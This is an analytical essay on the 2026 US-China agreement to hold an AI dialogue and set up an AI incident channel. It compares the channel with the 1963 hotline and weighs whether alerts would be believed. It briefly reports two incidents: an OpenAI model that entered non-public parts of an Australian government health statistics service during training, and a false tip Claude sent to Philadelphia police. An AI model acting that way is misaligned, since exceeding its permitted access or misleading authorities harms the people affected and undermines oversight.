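American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A Brookings essay calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania took the lead, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate technical AI rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about limits on AI chip sales.

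That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks again. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, while China was still deciding which ministry should take part.

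On September 8, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. China called the accusation groundless. Each government also suspected the other of using talk of AI danger as a trick. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese-backed media called Dario Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

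On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit, and by the time he left on the 25th the two leaders had agreed to set up a channel.

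### Two versions of one agreement

Each government published its own summary of what the leaders had agreed. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", with the next exchange due "by November 2026". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called these a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), with the next exchange "in November 2026". The ministry listed them seventh of the eight.

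"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese ministry kept "AI". This is probably harmless, but researchers use "superintelligence" for something far more capable than today's models. Without a shared definition, an official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing report could say that a failure by an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

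The two governments also emphasised different things. The first item on the Chinese list is a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi repeated in November, while American officials have talked more about alerts and testing. Moscow and Washington differed in a similar way over the agreements of 1972. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

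Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

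The narrower version would leave out a good deal, perhaps including cyber defences that strike back automatically, which may not count as major operations. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" over nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is involved, even without real control over the decision. But the new understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons.

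So far, Bessent's account is the only public evidence for it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report did not mention a military agreement or the incident channel. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (28 November 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

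### What nobody has announced

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out, several basic facts about the channel were still not public:

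- Staff. Neither government has said who would send or receive an alert. Bessent and He are economic officials who command no forces and run no AI laboratories.
- Trigger. Nobody has defined a reportable incident.
- Response. Nobody has said what either government should do after an alert, such as keeping records, shutting a model down or holding back from retaliation.

The governments may have settled some of this in private, but recent events show how hard the trigger would be to define. In June, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers, which seems to be exactly the kind of incident the channel is for. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December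 are a harder case. They could threaten China's security as much as America's, but no model had malfunctioned, and a detailed warning might show Chinese spies where to look.

A government might not believe even a clear alert, because the other side could attack on purpose and then use the channel to claim that a model had done it by accident. Suppose Beijing finds an American model in a power company's network and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose it also expects Washington to send an alert in 80 per cent of accidents and a false one in 40 per cent of attacks. An alert would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 per cent to only 67 per cent (0.8 divided by the sum of 0.8 and 0.4). If years of honest alerts convinced Beijing that only 10 per cent of attacks would come with a false one, an alert would raise the estimate to 89 per cent.

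These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem with silence. In the second case, if no alert comes, the chance that the intrusion was an accident falls from 50 to 18 per cent (0.2 divided by 0.2 + 0.9). So the more Beijing trusts the channel, the more an unreported accident looks like an attack. Accidents do go unreported, because Washington can't warn Beijing about something an American company hasn't noticed. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police. Similarly, McNamara couldn't warn Moscow about Maultsby's flight in 1962 before he knew about it himself.

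### Compared with the hotline of 1963

Newspapers have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

| | Hotline, 1963 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis, though both sides had proposed a link before | A summit, after a summer of incidents at American companies |
| From first American proposal to agreement | 14 months | Five days |
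| Technical detail | A signed memorandum covering the cable route, radio backup, teleprinters and encoding | None published |
| Users | Heads of government | Not public |
| When to use it | "In time of emergency" | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
| From agreement to working link | 71 days | No public sign of a working link after 71 days, on 5 December |
| First real test | The Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 | None known |

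The 2026 agreement took five days, which is enough time to agree on a sentence but not on equipment, staff and procedures. The negotiators of 1963 also left the definition of an emergency vague, and this did little harm because a president usually knows when there is a nuclear emergency. But an AI incident may start as a few odd entries in a company's records, and somebody has to decide whether to report them.

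The hotline's first test shows how a quick, specific alert can keep the other side from misreading an event. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate, so that Moscow would not think they were joining the war.

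The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which named the events that each side had to report at once, might be a better model for the AI channel. An equivalent for AI could require a report whenever a model gets into the other country's power grid, hospitals or military networks without its developer's permission. Officials could apply this rule without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

### Confidence-building, not arms control

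In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan sees the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, which might reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that it is not arms control, because it would not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between them or provide any means of verification or enforcement. In her account, both governments are competing hard over AI and want its military benefits, but they also worry about what it could do to decisions on nuclear weapons.

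This standard is sensible and rightly lowers expectations. An alert about an accident gives neither country much of a lead, which by McDonnell's reasoning should help the arrangement last. But the channel can do nothing about the danger in Tan's model, where both countries understand the risk and deploy anyway. It might stop an accident from becoming a war, but the race that causes accidents would continue.

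*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The Cold War record supports this. By October 1973 the American and Soviet navies had practised their common signals for more than a year, but nobody had practised the consultation that Washington skipped before its nuclear alert. A habit would also make reports easier to believe, because a government that has received twenty honest reports of minor faults has some reason to trust the twenty-first.

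Some Chinese scholars think the channel can work without much trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that it requires only that both sides acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. He suggests named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures, so that the governments can establish facts and intentions early. Sun does not speak for the Chinese government, however, and its officials have often said that political trust must come first. In May he also proposed extending the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions to other nuclear powers, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

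In Washington, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, has proposed a secure crisis channel with China modelled on the hotline. It would cover major malfunctions, loss of control over an autonomous system and other serious incidents. She published the idea on 7 October, twelve days after Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel, so that part added little. The rest of her plan may matter more. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that she also wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before a model's release and "reporting of serious failures". A duty to report would help with the problem of silence because Washington would hear about accidents sooner. Her party won control of Congress in November, but the plan is still only a proposal, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails.

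### Chips, copying and unanswered calls

Sceptics point out that little else has changed. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was easy to achieve but would do little to reduce competition.

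That is surely right about competition, but it isn't a strong argument against a channel. Throughout the life of the hotline, Washington restricted exports to the Soviet Union and each side spied on the other. The quarrel over copying is a bigger problem for the other part of Bessent's plan, the exchange of testing methods, because detailed test results can reveal what a model can do. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have also defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to say less.

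The record of unanswered calls is more worrying. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and had similar trouble in 2001 and over the balloon in 2023. Belgrade is the closest case to an AI accident, because Washington had done the harm and wanted to explain. An injured government may refuse to talk because it is angry or has not decided what to say. The 1963 hotline had an advantage here, perhaps unintended, because a teleprinter prints a message whether or not anyone wants to talk. An AI channel that delivered written alerts around the clock and required no reply would be harder to refuse than a telephone call.

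### Learning or diplomacy?

The channel would count as learning only if it reflected a change in what one of the governments believes. The American position has moved since Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025. Bessent now says that the two countries should move "from opaque to more transparency". The obvious experience to learn from is the run of incidents in the summer of 2026, but Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May, before the incident in Australia in June and the attack on Hugging Face in July. The alert system came up in September, after both, so the incidents may have prompted it.

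A simpler explanation is that the two leaders wanted a successful summit in the middle of a trade dispute, and a channel for AI incidents required almost no concessions. On the public evidence, the channel is ordinary diplomacy, perhaps with some simple learning in Washington, which still aims to win the race. It isn't shared learning yet. Both governments say that people must stay in control of AI, but they also signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and then held no official talks on AI between May 2024 and 2026.

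What the governments do next would be better evidence than what they have said:

- Ordinary diplomacy. Officials meet around summits, the channel stays on paper, and one side suspends it in the next quarrel, as China did with several military channels in 2022.
- Simple learning. Each government names the people responsible, tests the link regularly and makes its companies report serious failures within hours or days. The clearest sign would be a government reporting an embarrassing failure of its own that the other had not discovered.
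- Shared learning. A government that receives an alert holds back, and afterwards both change their rules in the same way. For example, both might stop automatic cyber defences from striking back across a border until somebody has used the channel.

None of these would show complex learning, which would require one of the governments to accept a slower pace or a smaller lead for the sake of safety.

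The November exchange should have provided some early evidence. By 17 November neither government had announced a separate date for it, although Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs will probably take up much of that meeting, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But the two leaders have also promised an "action plan" for the relationship, which could name the channel's staff and specify what they must report.
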